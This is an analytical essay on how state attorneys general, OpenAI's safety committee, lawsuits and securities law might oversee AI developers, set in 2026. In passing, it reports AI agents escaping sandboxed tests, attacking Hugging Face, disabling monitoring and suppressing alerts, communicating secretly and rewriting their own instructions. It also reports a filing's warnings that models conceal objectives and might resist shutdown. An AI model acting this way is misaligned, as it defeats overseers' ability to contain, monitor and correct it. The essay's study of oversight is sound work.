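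Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove some. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a clause in the corporation's charter that lets a two-thirds shareholder vote remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. The group, which includes lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring. It worried that investors could use the clause against directors who put the mission first.

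The most unusual term requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its public purpose against those interests, so they could decide that a safety delay costs too much.

The rule applies to safety and security issues, which the memorandum does not define beyond including the work of OpenAI's safety committee. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The rule also binds directors, not staff such as the on-call employees who let the ExploitGym test continue in June 2026. California would have to argue that the directors had failed to supervise those employees, or had themselves put money first in a related decision.

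The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also required a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the corporation's actions on safety. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

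It is unclear how much the halting power would have helped in July 2026, because the agents escaped during an internal test, not after a release. The committee's authority over development could cover such a test if someone told the committee about it. A September 2024 board resolution sets out the detailed powers, but OpenAI has not published it.

Almost every Foundation director also sits on the corporation's board and would be supervising decisions they had helped make. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who serves only on the Foundation's board. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their duties. Most of the corporation's directors must be independent, but the corporation's board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their judgement.

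### Delaware's statement of no objection

Jennings announced Delaware's decision on 28 October 2025. Her statement of no objection included nearly the same conditions, among them the Foundation's control of appointments, the duty to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, and the committee's power to halt releases. It also required that, within a year, two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board.

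The main differences are in the form of the two documents and in California's wish to keep OpenAI in the state.

| | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Supervision of charities that operate or hold assets in the state | Representation of the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits |
| Form | Memorandum signed with the nonprofit | Statement of no objection, conditional on OpenAI's commitments |
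| Meetings | Senior company staff every quarter; members of a Foundation board committee twice a year | The same |
| 21 days' notice | Changes of control, mission or the Foundation's share rights; moving a headquarters out of California | Changes of control, mission or the Foundation's share rights |
| Outside experts at the nonprofit's cost | Yes, to review changes that require notice | Yes, to review changes that require notice |
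| Disputes | San Francisco Superior Court | Right to seek a court's intervention |

Both states also wanted the corporation to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and start helping it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter a key concession. But Not For Private Gain argued that this promise would legally bind the corporation only if it were part of the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. California's memorandum commits the corporation to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the corporation will use.

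### What the two offices can demand

At the regular meetings, OpenAI must give California "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". This could include a serious incident, but the memorandum gives the state no right to inspect OpenAI's systems, interview its engineers or receive incident reports by a deadline. The Foundation directors required to be available are from its Mission and Strategy Committee, so the state could hold a year of meetings without questioning the safety committee.

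The 21-day notice is a firmer right. OpenAI must include every material fact, and the 21 days do not begin until it has. The state can ask for more information, which OpenAI must provide promptly. The memorandum does not let the state veto the change, so the state would have to go to court if persuasion failed. OpenAI must also tell California in advance about any material change to the safety committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

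California may hire outside experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review changes that require the 21-day notice. The Foundation would have to pay for a banker to study a takeover, but not for a computer scientist to study how a group of agents escaped their sandboxes. Bonta's office could pay the scientist itself, and it has been adding expertise. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* relayed a Reuters interview about a new programme for AI oversight in the office. The scientist would still need OpenAI's permission, or a separate legal power, to get inside the company.

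The most important separate power is the subpoena. At the end of September 2026, Bonta served one on OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office might have needed it less if the regular meetings had produced a full account, but its use doesn't prove that the meetings failed, because a subpoena also compels answers and builds a record for court.

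### Breach, remedy and duration

The memorandum does not define a breach or set any penalties. Missing a commitment, such as failing to appoint the second director, would plainly be a breach. California could also claim that OpenAI gave it false or incomplete information in 2025. The state's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, and the state reserved its rights.

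California would take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which both sides accepted in advance. A judge could easily order OpenAI to fill a board seat, but undoing the restructuring would be far harder because investors have committed large sums to the new corporation, including $122 billion in a March 2026 funding round. The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, so California would probably have to enforce many of the corporation's commitments through the nonprofit that controls it.

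It would also be difficult to prove that directors had put money ahead of the mission. The evidence would be in board papers and private discussions, and courts generally defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith. Not For Private Gain is more hopeful, reading the agreements as allowing the attorneys general to step in if the committee fails, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release. That reading of the directors' duty is reasonable, but nobody has tested it in court.

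An attorney general who sues a charity can ask the court to appoint a monitor. New York's attorney general requested one for the National Rifle Association after a jury found in 2024 that the nonprofit's longtime leader had misused its money. The judge barred him from holding a paid post there for ten years but refused to appoint a monitor, partly because of the cost and intrusion. A judge might be equally reluctant to appoint one at OpenAI, so a settlement seems the more likely route.

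California's memorandum took effect when the parties signed it and ends only if both agree in writing, so it could outlast the 20 years that an FTC order usually runs. Some of the Foundation's powers could end sooner, because they depend on special shares that its board may decide to give up. Giving them up would probably trigger the 21-day notice, as would some of the changes that might accompany OpenAI's planned share listing.

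### Is anyone in this arrangement a monitor?

No one in the arrangement fully serves as an independent monitor. The Safety and Security Committee does the checking, but its members are directors of the charity that controls the company, and the memorandum does not require them to report their findings to the state. The attorneys general are outsiders with authority, but they have no permanent inspector in the company. Their experts could examine a change of ownership but would not stay on afterward.

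The committee can stop a release, a power that a monitor normally lacks. Kolter gave some evidence that it uses its authority when he testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. He described two formal requests to delay models and other cases in which the committee's questions had caused a delay, and said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know which models he meant or why the committee wanted to wait.

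The harder problem is the committee's independence. The Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the corporation when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the corporation's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that this financial interest could bias the committee towards speed. The committee's members are not legally allowed to take that interest into account, but an outsider who gained nothing from the share price would be easier to trust.

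The committee may also be short of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The memorandum requires the corporation to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore insist on investigators if the committee lacks them.

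OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes researchers whom the company admitted in November 2026. They come closer to a standing inspector, but neither attorney general appointed them. If OpenAI and the states agreed that these researchers should also report to both attorneys general, the arrangement would look much more like a monitorship and would not need a new lawsuit.

### The first year

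Outsiders can verify little of what OpenAI has done under the agreements. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and judged OpenAI compliant with five. It presumed compliance with eight more, largely because it had found no public sign of a breach. One of those eight was the commitment to meet with the attorneys general, and the group found no public information about how often they meet or what they discuss.

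The group rated three commitments "potentially noncompliant", namely considering only the mission in safety matters, giving the Foundation enough resources, and keeping a majority of independent directors. It based the first finding largely on the Hugging Face attack, but it did not know whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. If the committee knew and let testing resume, its judgement is in question, but if nobody told it, the problem is how information reaches it, which a power to halt releases would not fix. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

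On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second Foundation-only director. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. Christiano is a prominent researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked for the US government on evaluating frontier models. He kept his government post but agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that job.

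His appointment gives the committee someone who can read a technical incident report and ask the right follow-up questions, which many corporate monitors would struggle to do at an AI company. It also leaves nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards. In October, critics of the restructuring published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". They cited a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras.

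Some of the critics' other charges are weaker. The *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, also reported that the word "safely" was gone. But the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, itself a critic, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. Delaware still describes the mission as including safe development. The *Report Card* also treats the memorandum as requiring the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly. The memorandum more generally requires the corporation to supply reasonable resources, so it is easier to complain about thin staffing than to claim a breach.

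In May 2026, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to the memorandum provided independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to the coalition. The coalition also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any share listing.

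OpenAI presents the arrangement as working. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it described the committee as governing safety across all of OpenAI and credited the attorneys general with helping to strengthen the framework. After the subpoena, a spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information and had strengthened safeguards across its research systems (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring at the Musk trial. He testified that the corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than critics think, but it is an odd description of a charity that can stop the corporation's releases.

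The agreements also commit the corporation to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. In September, Not For Private Gain noted that the first report was due soon and asked for an account of when the committee had used its powers and what it had known before the July attack. A report with those details would let outsiders judge the committee for the first time. When California sued OpenAI that November, it relied on public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither claim depends on the memorandum.

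### Developers with no controlling charity

These conditions do not apply to any other developer. California's memorandum binds only its parties, and the authority behind it came from OpenAI's history as a charity. Google and Meta are ordinary companies with no nonprofit above them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls, though a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect directors. If an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation neglects its public purpose, its shareholders can sue, but the attorney general cannot use charity law to sue on the public's behalf.

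The other developers also don't need an attorney general's consent to keep their present structure, so states lack the leverage they had over OpenAI. A state with a consumer-protection claim strong enough to make another developer settle could still ask for similar terms, such as directors who must put safety before profit or a committee with power to halt releases. It could also ask for an outside monitor.

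## Could the states' lawsuits against OpenAI end in a court-appointed monitor?

At least eleven states had sued OpenAI by the end of November 2026, and any of these cases could lead to a monitor. The attorneys general lack the leverage that California and Delaware had in 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. But a judge can impose terms on the company without its consent, and OpenAI has a reason to settle because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Texas has made the clearest request for outside oversight. It reportedly wants a court-approved evaluator to clear each new model before anyone in the state can use it.

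| Suit (2026) | Main allegations | Legal claims | Orders sought | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | ChatGPT harms users, and OpenAI markets it as safe | Unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | An end to the practices and to misleading safety claims; limits on collecting children's data | None requested |
| Eight states, 14 October | ChatGPT harms users; OpenAI misled them about safety testing; its agents endanger the public | Consumer protection and public nuisance | Changes to ChatGPT; limits on self-improving models | None reported |
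| Texas, 23 October | OpenAI misled consumers and failed to protect children | Deceptive trade practices and a children's online safety law | A ban on use by minors; approval of new models before release | A court-approved evaluator, according to press reports |
| California, 16 November | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate containment and misled the public about it | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changed practices and surrender of profits | None reported |

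### The suits about ChatGPT's users

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. Most of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concern harm to people who use ChatGPT. The state alleges that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters and collected children's data without their parents' consent. It also alleges that OpenAI did too little safety testing and that Altman pushed GPT-4o to release without enough review. These last two claims matter most for AI safety, because a court order addressing them would have to cover how OpenAI tests its models as well as how it advertises them.

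Florida is asking for a permanent injunction, damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but not for a monitor, an audit or compliance reports. It also makes a standard request for any other relief the court considers appropriate, which leaves some room for a monitor later. Florida also wants OpenAI to maintain reasonable procedures for protecting children's personal information. An independent assessor could check those procedures, but not how OpenAI contains its agents.

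More states became involved over the summer. In June, The Next Web (2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and that New York had subpoenaed its internal policies, among other records. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of states criticised OpenAI in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. They also demanded that the company stop the tests behind the attack until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A letter cannot compel OpenAI to comply, but if the demand became a settlement term, someone would have to judge whether the company had met it.

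On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions and helped them plan violence, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading users about whether its safety testing was adequate, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. If a court agreed, it could reasonably order outside checks on the testing.

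The October suits also cover more than chatbots. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes a passage in which Kansas alleges that OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, communicated in secret and wrote themselves new instructions. The states want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows they are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Press accounts of the eight suits mention no request for a monitor, but a judge could hardly apply that ban without expert help, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned.

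Eight courts could also issue different orders. Arizona's case is in Maricopa County, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, and Idaho's is in Ada County, according to KIVI-TV's *OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT safety, Idaho lawsuit claims*. A joint settlement could give all the states one monitor and one set of terms, which OpenAI would probably prefer too.

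OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". As for its agents, it said a review of what it calls misaligned models had found nothing comparable to the July attack.

### Texas's independent evaluator

IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* and Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification* both report that Texas wants OpenAI to get safety approval from a court-approved independent evaluator before releasing any new model to Texas users. The attorney general's announcement, as printed in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), does not mention an evaluator. The request is still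 reasonably well supported, but the two reports leave out who would pay, what standard the evaluator would apply and whether the state would see the results.

A refusal would keep the model out of Texas, but a review before release would not have covered the internal test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. To catch a failure like that, the evaluator would need continuing access to OpenAI's tests, and neither report describes such access.

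The request also goes well beyond the two laws Texas is using, which are its general law on deceptive trade practices and the SCOPE Act. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* explains that the SCOPE Act, a 2023 law, requires digital services to give parents tools to manage a child's account. A judge who found violations of both laws could easily order accurate advertising and proper age checks. The judge would find it harder to justify a review of every model for every adult in Texas, and OpenAI would ask why narrower orders weren't enough.

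It is also uncertain how long Texas will keep asking for an evaluator, because Attorney General Ken Paxton's term ends in January 2027 and his successor will decide whether to continue. Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund Paxton's US Senate campaign. OpenAI can use this to question the state's motives, though it doesn't make the legal claims wrong.

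### California's case about containment

California's suit deals most directly with AI safety. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while telling the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw such tests. The California Attorney General claims that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is the state's description of what OpenAI told its lawyers, and the incidents may range from trivial to serious.

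The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the corporation it controls. The complaint's title lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither the title nor that report mentions a monitor. "Other equitable relief" could include one, but the phrase is standard language and shouldn't be read as a request for one.

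If California does ask for a monitor, it has a good argument. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident OpenAI knew about. A judge who accepted this might conclude that the state could not rely on OpenAI to report its own failures. Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A monitor would therefore have to test OpenAI's records as well as read them.

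OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A judge will have to compare that account with what OpenAI handed over.

### How a violation could lead to a monitor

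State consumer laws generally let an attorney general ask a judge for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. As in an FTC case, the attorney general can prove deception without showing that anyone lost money. The court can make whatever orders are necessary to prevent the practice, including appointing a receiver.

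A receiver is a court officer who takes control of property or a business. A judge putting one in charge of OpenAI would be extraordinary. But if the law allows a judge to appoint a receiver, it very likely also allows the lesser step of appointing a monitor to check what the company does. The dispute would be about whether a monitor was necessary. OpenAI could point to the agreements it signed with embedded evaluators on the day California sued, and California could reply that no court can enforce that arrangement.

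The state would also have to show that the problem is likely to continue, because an injunction is meant to prevent future violations rather than punish old ones. OpenAI will say that it has repaired its test environment. The 80 incidents probably matter most on this point. If they show that OpenAI kept losing control of agents after promising repairs, a judge would have a reason to want someone to check the next repairs.

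Public nuisance law gives California a second route. A nuisance can be anything that injures health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and it is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. A court can then order the defendant to abate the nuisance, that is, to remove the danger or pay for its removal. Abatement might mean cleaning up a polluted site, and in OpenAI's case it could mean stopping certain tests until containment works and then proving that it still works.

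California courts have applied abatement broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund for removing the hazard, and the appeals court told the trial judge to hold a hearing on appointing a suitable receiver. That receiver was to manage money and repairs, so the case is only a partial precedent for appointing an outsider to examine a company's research.

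Other states' courts are less receptive to public nuisance claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. OpenAI would make the same argument about ChatGPT, and it could work well against Florida and some of the eight states. It seems weaker against California, because agents that leave a company's test systems and break into other people's computers look less like a product somebody bought than like something dangerous escaping from a factory.

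Settlements offer better precedents for a monitor. In 2012, 49 states and the federal government settled with the five largest mortgage servicers over abuses including improper foreclosures. An independent monitor tested the banks' compliance with detailed new rules and reported to the court, and California had its own monitor. Later, three large drug distributors agreed to a monitor in a national settlement after states and local governments sued over opioids, often on a public nuisance theory. In both cases, many states were negotiating together and the companies wanted to settle all the claims at once, and OpenAI is getting closer to that position.

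### How much California could collect

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two defendants California has named, which is a negligible amount for OpenAI.

The incidents are a poor way to count violations, however, because losing control of an agent isn't automatically an unlawful business practice, and some of the 80 may not count at all. For the deception claim, a court could also count each misleading statement or each person who received one. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million California subscribers and counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. A judge would be unlikely to impose the full amount, since the law requires the court to consider factors such as the seriousness of the conduct and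 the defendant's assets, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

Counting each violation separately can produce a large penalty, as it did in California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants. A San Diego judge found about 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law, mostly in materials sent to doctors and patients. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to about $344 million. An appeals court reduced it to about $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what the company's sales staff said in many conversations.

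Even a penalty of that size would be a one-off cost for OpenAI, but an injunction could change what the company does every day. Each intentional violation would carry a further penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A delay to a new model would probably cost OpenAI more than any of these penalties. The company may therefore care more about the wording of an injunction than about the penalty, and might accept a monitor in return for keeping control over when it tests and releases models.

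### What other technology cases obtained

The October suits follow a strategy that states used against Meta over harm to young users. That campaign included 42 attorneys general in 2023, and Newsroom America reports that it won $942 million. The settlement shows that states can win large sums with claims about a product's design. It is much weaker evidence that they can win oversight, since a company can pay a large sum without accepting an outside monitor.

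In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico's separate case against Meta ordered the company to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer law over children's safety on its platforms. The state then took its public nuisance claim to a judge and asked for changes to the platforms under independent oversight. The same sequence could suit California, because a state that has already proved deception to a jury has a much stronger case for a monitor than one that has only filed a complaint.

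Texas has already settled one case over advertising claims about generative AI, with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records. Pieces advertised an extremely low rate of serious errors, and Paxton's office alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate. In the September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty and accepted five years of duties, including telling customers about the tool's known risks. It also had to either explain how it calculated any accuracy figure it advertised or have an independent auditor check the product.

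The auditor in the Pieces deal was optional and would have dealt only with advertised performance. A similar deal with OpenAI might require it to justify what it says about ChatGPT's safety for teenagers, which it could do without letting outsiders examine its tests. Paxton's reported demand in 2026 goes much further, but states often ask for more than they expect to get.

### Monitor requests in private suits

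At least one family has asked a court to order quarterly compliance audits of OpenAI by an independent monitor. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they also ask for damages, age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide.

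The monitor requested by the family would check the safeguards listed in the order, so it would not have access to OpenAI's cyber tests. It could still see how the company measures dangerous responses and decides whether a safeguard works, which would be more access than anyone obtained from Pieces.

OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits, but they are less likely than the states' cases to lead to a monitor. Families can accept compensation and drop their other demands, and many will understandably want to avoid years of litigation. A private plaintiff who sues under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property, a condition that does not apply to the attorney general. Some plaintiffs need much more specific orders. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco judge to make OpenAI cut off one user and ensure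 that he had not opened new accounts. Such an order might protect her without any general oversight.

### OpenAI's likely defences

OpenAI can argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, a question courts have not settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The defence could still limit orders about what ChatGPT may discuss. It is weaker against a deception claim, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements, and weaker still against an order about isolating test systems.

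The Texas proposal is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Requiring a court-approved official to clear a model before the public can use it resembles a licensing system for speech, which American courts view with deep suspicion. Texas would answer that it wants to test a product for safety, as governments do with drugs. That argument is serious, but a judge could avoid the issue by appointing a monitor who reports problems after release and cannot block anything.

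Causation is likely to be OpenAI's best defence in the suits about suicide and violence. A person who harms himself or someone else usually has many influences, and his own decision comes between the chatbot's answer and the injury. In *Raine*, OpenAI has said that the teenager broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The states can partly avoid this problem through their deception claims, but to prove nuisance they must connect OpenAI's conduct to harm across a community. California's causal chain is much shorter, since OpenAI has publicly accepted that its own agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI can dispute how much the break-in harmed the general public in California.

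OpenAI may also argue that federal law or policy displaces state rules for AI developers. If that fails, it can still argue that an order is too vague, the reason a court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The eight states' demand that OpenAI show its models are aligned with human values would probably have the same problem. Appointing a monitor wouldn't solve it, because the monitor would end up inventing the rules, and OpenAI could fairly object that nobody had authorised that.

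California could ask for a more concrete order, such as one that forbids any route from a cyber test to the public internet, requires staff to respond to certain alerts within an hour, and suspends a test after an escape until someone outside the test team has found the cause. A monitor could check compliance through records, interviews and test alerts. But to write terms that fit OpenAI's systems, the state needs to know how the earlier failures happened, and it says OpenAI has not told it.

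## Could securities enforcement or shareholder suits bring in an outside reviewer?

Securities law could bring an outside reviewer into an AI company, but the reviewer would probably check what the company tells investors and might never test a model. The states suing OpenAI base their cases partly on its public statements about safety. If investors hear the same claims, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring its own case, and it has settled many cases by requiring the company to hire an independent compliance consultant. Shareholders can also sue, but they mostly win money rather than outside review.

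### When a safety claim becomes a securities matter

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, bans materially false statements in connection with buying or selling a security. It also bans statements that mislead by leaving out a material fact. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Materiality should be easier to show here than in consumer law, because an investor could lose a lot of money if a developer's safeguards failed.

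Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC has to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Under parts of a separate statute that covers the sale of securities, it has to prove only carelessness. The SEC doesn't have to show in either case that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, although private investors usually do.

In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, so a developer that never describes its containment systems is less exposed to these suits than one that describes them inaccurately. A company selling shares to the public has less freedom to stay silent, because its prospectus must set out the material risks.

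The anti-fraud rules also cover private share sales, so OpenAI could already be liable for anything misleading it told investors about safety in its March 2026 funding round. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. A few months earlier, OpenAI's board had briefly removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. As far as public reporting shows, no SEC case followed.

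Securities claims can rest on misleading statements outside financial documents. SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers used to get into US government networks, had published a security statement for customers on its website. The SEC alleged that the statement misdescribed the company's passwords and access controls. In July 2024 a federal judge let that claim proceed, because investors could read the website too, but dismissed most of the rest of the case. The SEC dropped what remained in November 2025. A safety framework on an AI developer's website could expose the developer to the same kind of claim, although the SEC's decision to drop the case suggests limited enthusiasm for bringing one.

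### The Anthropic and OpenAI listings

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its share registration on 1 June 2026, published the document on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after the company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI has ruled out listing in 2026, so there is no OpenAI prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) attributed the decision to safety, and Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

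Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 at SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights two unusually frank admissions. Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might make their alignment harder to measure. It also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic told investors that models might resist being shut down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and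 can't guarantee that they will be right.

The SEC did not check whether these statements were true. Its staff may ask a company to substantiate a claim in a draft or say more about a risk, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on its accuracy. The law relies instead on liability afterwards, so if a registration statement contains a material error, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them.

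Even under that right, damages count only losses below the offering price, which was $83 for Anthropic. Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 and later sold at $70 would have lost $41.50 a share but could recover at most $13. Investors must also trace their shares to the offering, a requirement the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023. Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Buyers on the Nasdaq may therefore struggle to prove that their shares came from the offering.

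### Fact, opinion, prediction or puffery?

Anthropic's statement about how much AI is speeding up its own research is a useful test of what investors can sue over. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" that threshold (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It added that it had not classified any current model as past the threshold and was still assessing the data (Elbadil, *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*).

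Documents could settle some of this, including whether the internal estimates pointed that way and whether Anthropic had classified a model by 2 November. If, hypothetically, researchers had concluded in October that a model was past the threshold, and managers had put off the formal classification until after the share sale, the statement would be literally true but probably still a misleading half-truth.

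Whether progress has accelerated "dramatically" is more a matter of opinion. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a company can be liable for an opinion in a registration statement if it does not sincerely hold that opinion, or if the statement misleads investors by leaving out important facts about the opinion's basis.

The word "imminently" makes part of the statement a prediction. A 1995 law protects listed companies from private suits over predictions if the company gives meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that it knew the prediction was false. This protection does not cover initial public offerings or cases brought by the SEC. Anthropic would have to rely on an older doctrine, developed by judges, under which specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a prediction.

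Courts treat very general optimism as puffery, on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on it. The "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility that Anthropic mentions on the cover of its filing would probably count as puffery, but a promise to run a named test before each release would not.

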